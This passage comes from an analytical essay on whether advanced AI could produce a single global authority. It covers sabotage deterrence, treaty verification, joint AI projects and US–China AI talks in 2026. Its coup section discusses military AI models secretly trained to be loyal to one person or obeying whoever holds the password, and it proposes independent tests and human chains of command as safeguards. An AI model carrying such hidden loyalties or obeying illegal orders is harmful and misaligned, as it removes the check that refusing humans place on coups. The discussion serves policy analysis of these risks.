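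Mazarr recommends nearly the opposite of MAIM. Both countries would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, disperse and protect their own data centres, and stay close enough in AI that neither feared sudden defeat. This seems the safer policy if progress is gradual. But if one project could pull far ahead in a few months, protecting data centres would also make a bid for supremacy harder to stop. Sabotage might then be the only way to stop it in time, though it would carry a serious risk of war.

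### Seizing one state first

Someone who seized a powerful state would start with control of its army, its tax revenue and perhaps the world's best AI companies. Until now, anyone attempting this has needed many helpers, who could refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained President Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow, but the forces they relied on did not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that replacing human officials and soldiers with AI could remove this check.

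If a coup needs 20 commanders and each has an independent 90% chance of obeying, the chance that all 20 obey is 12%. If 20 copies of one AI model hold these posts, they will probably all obey or all refuse. A coup would be harder than it is today if the model reliably refused illegal orders, but much easier if it obeyed whoever held the password. The greatest danger is that a head of state or a company's chief executive, acting alone, could change the model's instructions, or that somebody has secretly trained it to be loyal to them.

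Laws could require several institutions to approve any change to a military AI model, and outside experts could test the model for hidden loyalties. No current test could reliably rule out such loyalties, so keeping people in many military and government posts would be safer. Armies and governments still rely on people for nearly all of this work, so countries have time to set such rules before they need them.

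Control of one state would not make a singleton. If plotters seized the United States, they would have about a quarter of world output and a large nuclear arsenal, but China and Russia could still retaliate against an attack. American allies would have a strong reason to withhold the chipmaking machines and materials they control. The new rulers might still be more dangerous than an elected government, since nobody at home could stop them from taking enormous risks.

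A more direct route would be to seize many states at once. If dozens of governments bought their military AI from one company, a hidden loyalty in that AI could give the company's leader power over all of them. Great powers can protect themselves by building their own models, and those with nuclear weapons have the most reason to do so.

### What an agreement would need

States could also create a common authority voluntarily. Bostrom thinks a catastrophe could build support for one, and notes that the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars. But each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto any resolution authorising force against itself.

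An AI treaty would first need a way to detect cheating. Hendrycks and Khoja mention ways to verify where chips are and AI-assisted inspections of data centres. Counting chips could work well at first. Suppose a treaty bans training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. An Nvidia H100 chip might do about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, so a forbidden run would take 100,000 chips about a month and 1,000 chips almost eight years. Inspectors could therefore ignore small data centres. But if the computing needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds every year, then after three years 1,000 chips could produce an equally capable model in three and a half months. The treaty would have to keep lowering its limit, and inspectors would have to search many more places.

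Enforcement is harder still. Suppose the members jointly guard the largest data centres, which can run only with their permission. If every member must agree, nobody can use the data centres to seize power, but the authority can't use them against a member that cheats. If a majority is enough, the authority can act, but the strongest members may refuse to join because they could be outvoted. A treaty that leaves each great power with a veto, however useful, preserves a decentralised order.

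The members must also agree on how to divide the gains. Suppose two countries are racing for a prize worth 100, and the race would destroy 10 of that. If one has a 70% chance of winning, it expects 63 from the race and its rival expects 27, so both would accept a division of 65 to 35. But if each believes it has a 70% chance, each demands at least 63, and no division can satisfy both. If the race would destroy 40 instead, each demands only 42, and an equal split works. Shared fear of a disaster can therefore make agreement possible even between overconfident rivals.

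### Joint projects

Governments could go further and build advanced AI together. People often suggest CERN as a model. Its member states pay roughly in proportion to their national income, and each has one vote on its council. CERN also publishes its research, which would be dangerous for an AI project if the results could help somebody build a weapon.

Intelsat, which governments founded in 1964 to run communications satellites, is a more useful precedent for dividing power unequally. The American partner, Comsat, started with 61% of the shares and managed the system. Under a later agreement, each member's share depended on how much it used the satellites, and no member could cast more than 40% of the votes. Members also had to consult Intelsat before setting up international satellite systems of their own.

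The United States could accept these terms because sharing satellites did not threaten its security. It would be much more reluctant to give up control of an AI system that might decide a war. A joint project with only its allies would produce a stronger bloc, and China might see the project as an attempt to gain supremacy. Even a project that included every strong developer would have to stop members from leaving to build their own systems.

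### Diplomacy in late 2026

The United States and China are far from any such agreement, but they have started to talk. In September 2026, the two governments announced a dialogue that was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after President Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese government calls them the "AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

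The incident channel still needs rules. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo says both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree which ones to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the two countries can manage now.

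Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than the agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But this is Bessent's account of a conversation, and he described no way of checking compliance. The agreement also offers little protection against a coup, because the human involved could be the one staging it. To guard against that, military decisions would need to involve many people who could refuse.

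The United States and China kept competing during the talks. Bessent said that American companies needed to keep their lead, and the United States tightened its chip controls in the week of the meeting. Trump told the other leaders in Shenzhen that his country opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Xi has called for international cooperation and promoted open-source AI, which would spread the technology without giving anyone authority over it. The chip dispute remained unresolved, and the two presidents planned to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

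Some AI companies have asked for more coordination. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord is voluntary, with no legal penalty for breaking it.

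These steps could make accidents and misunderstandings less likely, but none of them gives anyone authority over a great power. The table compares ways someone could gain that authority.

| Route | What it needs | What exists now | Signs of movement | What could block it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conquest or coercion | Protection from nuclear retaliation, a large arsenal of new weapons, and a way to stop rivals from rearming | Large AI and weapons programmes, but no reliable way to disarm a major nuclear power | Continuous tracking of submarines and missile trucks; defences that can stop hundreds of warheads | Decoys, quieter submarines, sabotage, or rivals copying the technology |
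| A coup in one state, followed by conquest | Obedient AI in the army, police and government, then the means to disarm other states | Human soldiers and officials who can refuse orders | AI replacing commanders under one person's control | Many people in the chain of command, independent tests of military AI, and other states' nuclear weapons |
| A treaty with a common authority | Reliable inspections, power to overrule the strongest member, and an accepted division of gains | US–China talks and a planned incident channel | Inspections of each other's data centres; binding limits on training; great powers giving up their vetoes | Hidden computing, overconfidence, or one great power's refusal |
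| A joint AGI project | Every strong developer as a member, shared control of the AI, and a ban on rival projects | No joint project between the United States and China | Governments pooling chips and closing their national projects | Fear of being outvoted, disputes over shares, or a strong developer that stays outside |
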